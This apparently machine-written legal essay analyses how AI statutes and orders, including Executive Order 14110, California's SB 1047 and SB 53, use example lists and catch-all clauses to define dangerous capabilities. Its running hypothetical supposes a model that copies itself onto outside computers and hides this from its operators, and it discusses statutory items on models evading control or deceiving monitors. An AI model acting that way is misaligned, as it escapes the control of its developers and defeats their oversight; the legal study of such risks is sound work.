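# Using Example Lists to Define Dangerous AI Capabilities in Law

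## The parts of a hazard definition

A hazard definition is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) law that specifies which capabilities or harms the law covers. Many hazard definitions that governments have written since 2023 combine a broad phrase, such as "a serious risk to public safety", with a few examples, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. The drafters hope the examples will show what the broad phrase means. Legislatures have used this method for centuries, including in criminal, tax and bankruptcy statutes. It does not always work, because a reader who meets a case the examples leave out has to decide what category the examples illustrate.

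A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. Early drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the term "hazardous capability" instead. Few lawmakers want to put the same duties on every AI model, so they need a term like this to identify which models the duties apply to.

### Who has to read it

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI about how statutes identify the most advanced AI systems, describes the problems an unclear definition causes. Some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, while others unintentionally do less and are penalized. The public gets more litigation over the law's scope, more expensive enforcement, and less protection from the risk that prompted the law.

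Developers are the first to read a hazard definition, and they have to guess whether it will cover a model they are planning, because nobody can measure most capabilities until training has finished. The amount of computation used in training is much easier to apply as a test, since a company can estimate it beforehand and an official can check it afterwards. Several measures therefore use a threshold, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to pick out the models they cover. But computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models below the threshold. A drafter who is worried about particular dangers will eventually have to describe them in words.

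Enforcement agencies read those words next, and often write a more detailed definition of their own. Until 2024, federal courts in the United States had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge. The Institute's paper illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy, which sets efficiency standards for "small electric motors", issued a rule that counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as small. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors from 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to qualify. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and upheld the rule in 2011. Today the court would compare the two readings itself and choose the one more faithful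 to the statute, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent in *Loper Bright* that courts would come to "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. According to the paper, she somewhat overstated the point, because Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. Where Congress has not done so, a judge with no technical training may make the final decision on what counts as a dangerous capability, relying mainly on the text of the law, including its examples.

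### The five parts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large model trained on broad data with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. After the words "such as by", the definition listed three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and permitting a model to evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

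The phrase "serious risk" is the general standard, broad wording that someone must apply case by case. A definition may also have a severity threshold, which sets the amount of harm required, such as a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. The order named kinds of risk but had no severity threshold, so only the word "serious" indicated how large the risk had to be. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines "catastrophic risk" by both a severity threshold and a list of causes of harm.

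The three items are the examples, and an example can need almost as much interpretation as the standard it illustrates. Here, a reader must decide how far a model has to lower a barrier to lower it "substantially" and which cyber operations are "powerful."

A connecting phrase, here "such as", links the standard to the examples. It marks the list as open, meaning that the items illustrate a wider class, including things the list doesn't name. A closed list covers only its own items, and drafters usually signal one by writing that a term "means" those items. The remaining part, which the order lacked, is a catch-all clause that extends a list to unnamed items with wording such as "other harms of comparable severity".

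### One clause in four versions

Suppose a state requires developers to notify a regulator before releasing any model with a dangerous capability, and the law's drafters are choosing among four definitions of that term.

| Version | "Dangerous capability" means… |
|---|---|
| Bare standard | any capability that poses a serious risk to public safety |
| Closed list | the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid |
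| Open list | any capability that poses a serious risk to public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid |
| List plus catch-all clause | the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, or to cause other harm of comparable severity |

A developer now finds that its new model can copy itself onto outside computers and hide this from the staff who run it. The model cannot help a would-be bioterrorist or attack a power grid. The executive order listed evasion of human control as a danger, but none of the four versions does. Must the developer notify the regulator?

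Under the bare standard, whether a company must notify depends on how likely the copying is to lead to injury, how bad the injury would be, and whether "serious" refers to the likelihood, the injury, or a mix of the two. More cautious companies would notify when less cautious ones would not, and it is hard to call either decision unreasonable. The regulator has to answer the same question while knowing less about the model.

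The closed list clearly excludes this model, so the law does nothing about it, however alarming its behaviour turns out to be. Closing the list also does not make its items more precise. People can still argue about how much help counts as "help", or whether a chemistry graduate is a non-expert.

Whether the open list covers self-copying depends on how the reader takes the examples. A reader who treats them as illustrations goes back to the standard and asks whether self-copying poses a serious risk to public safety, now with some idea of the scale the drafters had in mind. Another reader may treat them as a sample of the class and look for what they have in common. In both listed cases, a person with bad intentions could use the model as a weapon. If that is the common feature, self-copying falls outside the definition, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour and doesn't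 require a malicious user. But both cases could also harm people who have never dealt with the model or its maker, and self-copying may well fall inside the definition if that is the common feature.

The catch-all clause spares the reader some of this, because "comparable severity" names the feature to compare. But the reader still has to work out how indirect the harm can be. Self-copying hurts nobody directly, and any harm comes from what the copy does later. Advice on making a biological weapon also hurts nobody until someone follows it, so the list evidently covers some capabilities that cause harm only indirectly. The developer also has to decide how severe the listed items are before comparing anything with them, since a biological weapon might kill four people or four million.

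A severity threshold would settle that last point. If the catch-all read "or to cause an event that kills more than 100 people", the developer would not have to argue about what a typical biological weapon does. The developer would still have to forecast whether the copying could lead to such an event, and the clause would not specify how probable the event must be.

### Rules, standards and catalogs

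Legal theorists would call the bare standard a standard and the closed list a rule. In the usual example, "no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule and "no excessive speed" is a standard. *Standard Textualism*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, follows a common view that the difference is one of degree and depends on vagueness. A term is vague when it has borderline cases. If someone asks for "a bunch of chairs" for a meeting, two chairs are too few and fifteen are plenty, but five could be argued either way. Most terms are vague along several dimensions at once, including "chair" (with a low enough back, it becomes a stool). "Serious risk to public safety" is also vague in this way, because probability, number of victims and severity of injury can vary separately.

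The article also distinguishes vagueness from breadth. Adding an exhaustive list of vehicles to "No vehicles in the park" makes it more rule-like, whether the list covers more or less than the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". A legislature can therefore write an AI law that is both clear and broad, and could in principle list forty capabilities as precisely as two.

Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. A rule is worth the extra expense when the same conduct recurs often, as speeding does. Dangerous capabilities don't fit this condition well, because few companies train the most advanced models and each new model may do things its predecessors could not. Rules can also become outdated. American export controls of the 1990s defined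 a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines kept exceeding the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. On cost alone, a legislature might therefore lean towards a standard, but developers and courts would then bear the expense of working out what the law requires for each model.

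In *Catalogs* (2015), Parchomovsky and Stein claim that this choice leaves out a third kind of legal command, which they trace back to 1596 in English law. A catalog lists two or more items that share a feature and adds a general category that lets courts include similar, unlisted items. The general category may be worded as "and the like" or "such as", so both the open list and the catch-all version of the invented clause have the outward form of a catalog.

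Parchomovsky and Stein's main example is a law against leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked car. The words "dog" and "cat" work as a rule, so a court may not excuse someone who leaves a dog in the car, whatever the circumstances. The words "another pet" give the judge a little discretion. Hamsters and rabbits may qualify. A pet alligator does not, because people do not ordinarily keep alligators at home for company. The judge may not extend the law to alligators on the grounds that they also suffer in hot cars and that the law aims to prevent cruelty. Parchomovsky and Stein call this "weak" discretion, a term from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, meaning that the judge decides within limits set by the listed items.

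On their account, a catalog provides certainty with less drafting than a rule, because the legislature spells out only the cases it already knows and leaves the others to comparison. It also limits judges more than a standard does, because they must compare the new case with the listed ones and may not ask which outcome would be best policy. A catalog should improve over time, because each case a court adds gives later readers another item for comparison.

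Parchomovsky and Stein state openly that a catalog depends on its items sharing a salient characteristic, one that stands out to the people who have to apply the law. The pets example meets this condition, because everyone knows what a pet is and the statute uses the word. Their other main example fits less well. American bankruptcy law does not cancel debts that arise from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation" by someone in a position of trust, and in its dictionary sense "defalcation" can cover any failure to meet an obligation. The characteristic that fraud, embezzlement and larceny share could be the wrongdoer's bad faith, in which case an honest blunder with a client's money does not count, or the victim's loss, in which case it does. Parchomovsky and Stein favour bad faith, as the Supreme Court did, and they defend the choice partly by pointing to the provision's punitive purpose.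 But a catalog was supposed to let people apply the law without consulting its purpose. They would answer that such cases are exceptional and come from poor drafting.

The theory behind the assumption also has a weakness. Parchomovsky and Stein take their account of categories from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that chess, roulette and ring-a-ring o' roses are all games although no single feature unites them. He called their overlapping likenesses "family resemblances". People may well sort things this way, but that does not help a court that has to name the common denominator of a list.

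The term "dangerous capabilities" seems more like "defalcation" than "pets", because a judge has no settled everyday usage to consult. Even the two items in the invented clause share several features, and whether the clause covers self-copying depends on which feature the judge picks. The bare standard poses a different kind of problem. *Standard Textualism* distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. A word is ambiguous when it has a few separate meanings and the reader must choose one, as with "chairs", which might mean furniture or heads of department. "Serious risk" is vague, so the reader has to find a point on a scale. A list whose items share several features is closer to ambiguous, because the reader must choose a feature before looking for a point on a scale.

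There are two hypotheses to test. The anchoring hypothesis is that examples show roughly how much harm, and of what sort, the drafters of a vague standard meant, so readers who would have disagreed about "serious risk" on its own come closer together. The second-puzzle hypothesis is that readers must work out what the examples have in common as well as what the standard means. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) lent support to the second hypothesis when it distinguished ordinary "substantial risk" laws from one that tied its risk standard to "a confusing list of examples". If the anchoring hypothesis is right, people who read the open list should agree more often about the self-copying model than people who read the bare standard. If the second-puzzle hypothesis is right, they should agree no more often, and perhaps less, and they should argue about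 which feature of the examples matters.

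## How American AI laws have written their lists

The four invented versions of the clause have close counterparts in American law. Federal officials wrote an open list in 2023. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill containing a list with a catch-all clause, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the state enacted a closed list. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both California bills, so their successive drafts show how nineteen months of objections changed one set of examples.

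### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) used the term "dual-use foundation model" to identify companies that would have to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. Under the definition in section 3(k), a model must first have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), learn from broad data, generally without human labels, and apply across a wide range of contexts. The general standard about tasks that "pose a serious risk" applies only to models that meet these conditions, so a small specialised model falls outside the definition whatever it can do.

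The standard also covers a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, and a model still counts if the developer releases it with safeguards meant to keep users from the unsafe capabilities. The examples therefore describe what a model could do with its protections removed, so a company could not take a model out of the definition by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents.

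Of the three examples after "such as by", the first two have words of degree, "substantially" and "powerful", but the third, on evading human control or oversight, has none. Taken alone, the third would cover a chatbot that conceals a small mistake from its operator, and only the earlier phrase "serious risk" excludes such cases. But because the third example concerns a model's own behaviour, it also shows that misuse isn't what the examples have in common. Without it, a reader might conclude that the order was about people who misuse AI.

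Section 1 of the order mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs among the harms of irresponsible AI use. Section 2 describes the "most pressing security risks" and names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The weapons and cyber examples clearly come from the risks in Section 2. A developer whose model was very good at disinformation could have argued that the drafters had considered disinformation and chosen not to use it as an example. A regulator could have answered that "such as" allows the definition to cover risks that aren't listed.

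After revoking the order, President Trump directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under it, including policies and regulations (Federal Register, 2025).

### SB 1047, from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Wiener's first bill put the specific items first and the general words last. In the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as he introduced it on February 7, 2024, a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable any of four harms:

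- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone makes or uses;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it;
- "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the first three.

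The fourth item was the catch-all clause. The definition had no other general standard, so a reader had to compare any unlisted threat with the three listed ones. This was awkward because the three didn't share a measure of severity. Two set a threshold of $500 million in damage, while the weapons item referred to "mass casualties", which the bill did not define.

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A covered model was, roughly, one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or one that performed about as well. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further to bring the capability out.

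The catch-all clause was hard on developers because they had to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If they could, they had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, they had to adopt safeguards before training began. A company can test a finished model for help with nerve agents, but it is much harder to rule out every other threat of comparable severity in a model that does not exist yet, because nobody has a list of those threats.

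According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), which considered the bill in April, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a model deleted or fully shut down, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

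By June the bill used both "hazardous capability" and "critical harm". It defined critical harm by reference to hazardous capability, which it defined as the capability to enable one of the listed harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) dropped "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill around "critical harm". The list now described events instead of model abilities, although a developer still had to judge whether its model could cause those events.

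The committee also removed the requirement that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Because the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it, the bill might not have covered the robot. Wiener and the bill's sponsors explained that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee wrote a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee called this solution imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

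The California Legislature passed the bill at the end of August under a slightly altered title, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). No amendment had changed the weapons item. Amendments to the cyberattack item had added mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million in damage, and the item now required that the model carry out the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it.

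The item on autonomous crime changed most. The February version covered any violation of the Penal Code and relied on the $500 million threshold to exclude minor offenses. The Assembly committee limited it to serious or violent felonies. The final version dropped that limit and covered a model that acted with limited human oversight, caused death, great bodily injury or loss of property, and did something that would, for a human, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. To apply this, a reader has to imagine a human doing what the model did and decide what that human was thinking, but the text doesn't specify what mental state to assume. If a model drained thousands of bank accounts while carrying out a badly worded instruction, the reader could compare it to a person who did so on purpose, who would be a thief, or to one who did so by honest mistake, who might not be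 guilty of anything.

The catch-all clause changed least. The "threats" of February became "grave harms", and the test of "comparable severity" stayed the same. A threat can exist before anyone is hurt, so the new wording better matched a definition that was now about harms. The amendments to the other items probably did more to clarify the clause than the new wording did. Once all three listed items included mass casualties, readers could see a shared measure of severity, though the bill still put no number on it.

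The final text also had three exclusions. The first was for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, which addressed part of the flaw the committee had admitted. The second was for harms from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause them. The third was for harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. These exclusions are also examples of what the drafters did not mean, and they show that the drafters were concerned with what the model itself added to the danger.

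### The dispute over vagueness

Critics called SB 1047 vague from the spring hearings to the final vote, but they meant several different things by it. Much of the criticism concerned how sure a developer had to be that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that companies had to affirm this before they had begun to test the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model to test it. The Assembly committee quoted the complaint in its analysis and removed the requirement to make this determination from the bill.

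Supporters thought the critics were exaggerating. A Brookings analysis pointed out that opponents often spoke of having to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, when the bill at that stage required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty. By August the wording had changed again, to a duty of "reasonable care". CalChamber then asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse by someone else.

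This part of the dispute had little to do with the examples, because even a developer who knows exactly what a biological weapon is may not know how much testing will satisfy the attorney general.

A second complaint was about the events that developers had to report. In April CalChamber (2024) called the definition of an "AI safety incident" vague, citing the item about a model that autonomously engages in a sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour. The drafters had not explained how long a sequence had to be or what made behaviour unsafe. By June they had removed the word "unsafe" and limited incidents to those that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so both lists now depended on the definition of critical harm.

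Other critics attacked the bill in more general terms. In August CalChamber (2024) called its standards and definitions "vague, overbroad and impractical". Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, told Fortune (2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". Wiener replied in the same article that it was a "light touch, basic safety bill". The Assembly committee made the same case in more detail, arguing that the bill prohibited releasing a model only in extreme cases, where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

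CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators before the last vote, attacked the list itself. It complained that the definition of critical harm was so broad that it included automated phishing campaigns (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) along with weapons of mass destruction. This was partly true of the final text. A model that ran such a campaign with little human oversight and caused $500 million in losses would have met the item on autonomous crime. A model that only drafted the messages for a human fraudster would not have met it, and an ordinary campaign would have caused far smaller losses. The objection is also about the list's breadth rather than its clarity. If the list clearly covers autonomous fraud on that scale, a developer can tell what is covered, even if it thinks the list should cover less.

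The catch-all clause was easier to criticize as vague. Critics worried that "comparable severity" might mean any harm that cost $500 million, so a popular model could reach the threshold through many small medical errors or phishing emails. In the spring of 2024, some of the bill's defenders replied that the listed examples ruled this out. If the dollar amount were enough, they argued, the drafters could have written it alone and would have had no reason to specify critical infrastructure or autonomous crime. They concluded that an unlisted harm had to resemble the listed ones in some further way, such as being sudden and acute.

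This is a good argument, but it shows only that the money can't be the whole test. It does not identify the further resemblance, and opponents pointed out that the bill left "severity" undefined. A court might decide that comparable severity meant either a worse kind of harm that cost less than $500 million or a milder kind that cost more. That reading would give the specific items a purpose but still cover almost anything. Even some defenders accepted that medical errors might count if they added up to billions of dollars, and suggested adding words to limit the clause to acute harms. The August text has no such words. It may also have weakened the defence by extending the item on autonomous crime to crimes of gross negligence. A doctor whose gross negligence kills a patient can be guilty of manslaughter, so an autonomous medical system that caused mass casualties could arguably have fallen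 under a listed item.

The exchange gives some support to the second-puzzle hypothesis, because the two sides had to argue about what attacks on infrastructure and autonomous crimes have in common, as well as how bad a harm has to be. But the examples also gave the defenders an argument against the widest reading of the clause, which a bare standard would not have done. The participants already disagreed about the bill, so their readings are weak evidence of how a neutral reader would have understood it.

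Late in the summer, the clarity of the definition was only one of many objections to SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, an AI developer, had told the governor that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though the company remained wary of overly broad enforcement. A coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* called the listed harms "entirely theoretical" and cited the weapons item. The signatories evidently understood what the bill meant by a weapon that causes mass casualties but doubted that AI would help anyone build one.

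Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill left the argument about "comparable severity" unresolved, because he objected to the bill on other grounds. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions.

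### SB 53 and the closed list

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. It mainly required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it did not prohibit the release of dangerous models.

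The version of July 8, 2025, which the same committee analysed, had two linked definitions. A "dangerous capability" was the capacity of a model to do any of four things:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- engage, with limited human intervention, in conduct that would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a human committed it;
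- evade the control of its developer or user.

A "catastrophic risk" was a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities would materially contribute to a disaster involving one of these capabilities. The disaster had to kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

This arrangement separated the kind of danger from the amount of harm. The executive order's examples were meant to express both, with words like "substantially" and "powerful". The capability list in the July draft did not need such qualifiers, because the severity threshold was in the other definition. A model that could help someone deface a shop's website had a dangerous capability, since that is a cyberattack, but it posed no catastrophic risk unless the attack could hurt a hundred people or cost a billion dollars.

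The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also tried to explain what the four capabilities had in common, writing that each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. That fits weapons and large cyberattacks well, but it fits theft and extortion badly, since many thieves have no special expertise, and it hardly applies to a model that evades its developer's control. For these last two items, the committee instead cited models' ability to act with little or no human prompting. So even people who knew why each item was on the list needed two common features to account for four examples. This does little harm in a closed list, because nobody has to extend it. If the July draft had included a catch-all clause, the choice between the two features could have decided cases.

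The version of September 5, shortly before the bill became law, merged the two definitions by moving the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presented this as one of several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The new definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model provides expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of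 its developer or user.

Halving the number of casualties widened SB 53's definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The July version covered models that assisted in a cyberattack. The September version moved cyberattacks into the item on autonomous conduct and dropped the word "assist." A model that gives a human hacker expert help with an attack on a hospital network no longer fits, because a human is in charge, though a model that gives the same help with a biological weapon still does. SB 53 is the first of these texts to leave out ordinary assistance to hackers. The executive order had included tools that enable offensive cyber operations, and SB 1047 had included precise instructions for them.

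The July draft also allowed the harm to arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the September version allows only a single incident. This requirement excludes diffuse harms more directly than the examples in SB 1047 did. Ten thousand separate medical errors are not one incident on any natural reading, and a developer can see that without working out what a list of examples has in common. Some cases will still be borderline, such as a fraud campaign that runs for a month, but the question will be what the ordinary word "incident" covers.

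The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. Without that last exclusion, a one-day fall in the stock market could easily have met the billion-dollar damage threshold.

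SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no catch-all clause. It omits the phrase "comparable severity" and does not otherwise cover unnamed causes. The law also provides no easy way to add new ones. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, regulators could likewise revise the computing thresholds but not the harms, though that bill's catch-all clause could cover dangers that nobody had foreseen. Under SB 53, the legislature has to add such dangers itself.

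The definition also matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer that misjudged a critical harm might have released a model illegally. The bill's final version set the maximum penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a newly trained covered model, that maximum would always have been above $10 million, because the computing power had to cost more than $100 million. Under SB 53, a developer mainly has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid false or misleading statements about those risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which the drafters reduced from $10 million.

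SB 53 has a separate closed list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The list has four items:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or removal, if it results in death or bodily injury;
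- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July version of the first item did not require injury, so any theft of a model's weights would have been reportable. Now a company that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service has no duty to report under that item until somebody is hurt. The loss-of-control item originally covered property damage too. Only the deception item still applies before any harm has occurred, and the September amendments tied it to catastrophic risk. The executive order's third example also included deception, as one means of evading human control. SB 53's drafters put evasion in one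 list, without specifying the method, and deception in the other.

### Later laws and a test in place of a list

California was the first state with a law on frontier models. New York now has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315, which became law in July 2026.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to define dangerous models without examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to define a "covered frontier model" by August 1, 2026. A classified benchmarking process is to determine whether a system's cyber capabilities qualify it. A developer can then volunteer for a review that gives the government 30 days to examine a new system before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

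This order focuses on one kind of danger, while Biden's gave examples of three, and it uses a test result instead of words like "powerful". A test can set a clearer threshold than any list of examples, at least for the capability it measures. But companies cannot look up a classified test in advance, and one of the main reasons to put examples in a law is to give developers advance notice.

The executive order of 2023 and the main versions of the two California bills compare as follows.

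| Text | Connecting words | Listed items | Catch-all clause | Threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | "such as by" | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful offensive cyber operations; evasion of human control by deception or obfuscation | None; the general standard comes before the examples | None beyond "serious risk" | None in the definition |
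| SB 1047, early 2024 | "any of the following harms" | Weapons causing mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime | "Other threats" of "comparable severity" | Mass casualties for weapons; $500 million for the other two | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% |
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | "any of the following harms" | The same three, with cyberattacks limited to those the model conducts or gives precise instructions for | "Other grave harms" of "comparable severity" | Mass casualties for weapons; mass casualties or $500 million for the other two | Up to 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% |
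| SB 53, July 2025 | "any of the following", in a separate definition of "dangerous capability" | Expert-level weapons help; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; serious crime with limited human intervention; evasion of control | None | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Civil penalty, amount not yet specified |
| SB 53, September 2025 (became law) | "any of the following", inside the definition of "catastrophic risk" | Expert-level weapons help; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Up to $1 million |

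## The words that open or close a list

A court that finds a list in a statute usually asks first whether the list is complete. If it is, the law does not cover a capability missing from the list, however dangerous. If the list is open, the court still has to decide what else belongs in it. Whether a list is complete depends mainly on a few small connecting words, and lawyers were arguing about those words long before they appeared in AI laws.

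### "Means" and "includes"

The lawyers who write bills for the U.S. House of Representatives follow a convention set out in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). If X "means" A, B and C, it covers only those three things, but if X "includes" them, it covers those three and may also cover others.

"Includes" leaves room for unnamed items and guarantees that the named ones count. Suppose a law provides that "dangerous capability" includes the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability can't escape the law by arguing that most non-experts would fail at some later step. *A Checklist for Drafting Stipulative Definitions* (1989), a column in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, gives a more practical reason to prefer "includes": it can save drafters from writing exhaustive lists.

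The leading case on "including" concerned $8.02 of North Dakota sales tax. A federal land bank, one of the lenders Congress had created to offer farmers cheap credit, foreclosed on some farms in the state and bought lumber and other materials to repair them. Federal law exempted every such bank, "including the capital and reserve or surplus therein and the income derived therefrom", from state taxation. The state's supreme court treated the words after "including" as the limits of the exemption and held that the bank had to pay the sales tax.

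The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Federal Land Bank of St. Paul v. Bismarck Lumber Co.* (1941). Citing *Phelps Dodge v. Labor Board* from earlier that year, it held that "including" signals "simply an illustrative application of the general principle". It also noted that Congress had made an exception for taxes on the banks' real estate, which would have been unnecessary if the exemption covered only the items after "including". The same reasoning could help courts interpret an AI law such as SB 53. That law excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage, which suggests that its drafters thought the words about property might otherwise cover it.

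But the land bank's case was easier than most AI cases would be. Once the Court had decided that the list was open, it could rely on the word "taxation", which obviously covers a sales tax. A court would get much less guidance from the phrase "serious risk to public safety".

The Texas Legislature wrote this reading of "includes" into law in the 1980s, in a provision for interpreting its codes. Under that provision, "includes" and "including" are terms "of enlargement and not of limitation or exclusive enumeration", and using them creates no presumption that the law excludes whatever it doesn't mention. Where no such provision exists, a drafter has to define "includes" in the bill or trust judges to read it the same way.

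### "But not limited to" and "such as"

Bryan Garner, who teaches legal drafting, complains in a LawProse lesson that some courts have read "including" as introducing a complete list, which he thinks no competent drafter could have intended. Many lawyers guard against this reading by writing "including but not limited to". Garner finds the phrase wordy and recommends defining "including" that way once in each document, then using the single word.

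The House drafters consider "including, but not limited to" redundant, and they warn that using it in some places can lead readers to infer a limit where it is missing. Suppose section 4 of an AI law covers cyberattacks "including, but not limited to," attacks on power grids, and section 9 covers weapons "including" biological ones. A company whose model can help make chemical weapons could argue that the legislature meant to close the list in section 9, since it explicitly left the one in section 4 open. Garner's single definition avoids this problem if it applies to the whole law.

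Micheli (2026) gives the opposite advice in *Drafting Definitions in Regulations*, a California Globe column, telling drafters to write "includes, but not limited to" when a definition should add to a word's usual meaning. He repeats the advice for statutes in *Micheli Files*. Drafters who follow Micheli will use different words from those who follow the House guide to mean the same thing, and a judge may see a difference that neither intended. This risk is greater in state courts, which routinely consult their legislatures' drafting manuals, than in federal courts, which have largely ignored such manuals.

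The longer phrase may also achieve less than drafters expect. Adams's *Another Case Holding that "Including But Not Limited To" Is Restrictive* describes a decision that limited the general words to things of the same kind as the listed ones, despite the phrase. A reader learns from "but not limited to" that there are more items, but not what sort. Adams writes guides to contract drafting, but the problem is the same in a statute.

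A reader commenting on Adams's *An Update on “Including But Not Limited To”* counted five possible meanings of "including" and thought "including without limitation" could have the same five. Here each meaning is applied to the invented notification law's open list, with "including" in place of "such as", and to the model that copies itself onto outside computers.

| What "including" might mean | Does the law cover the self-copying model? |
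|---|---|
| Only the listed items | No |
| At least the listed items, and possibly more | Possibly, if it poses a serious risk |
| The listed items, and definitely more | Some unnamed capability must count, but not necessarily this one |
| The listed items, which also limit the class | Only if it shares the feature that unites the examples |
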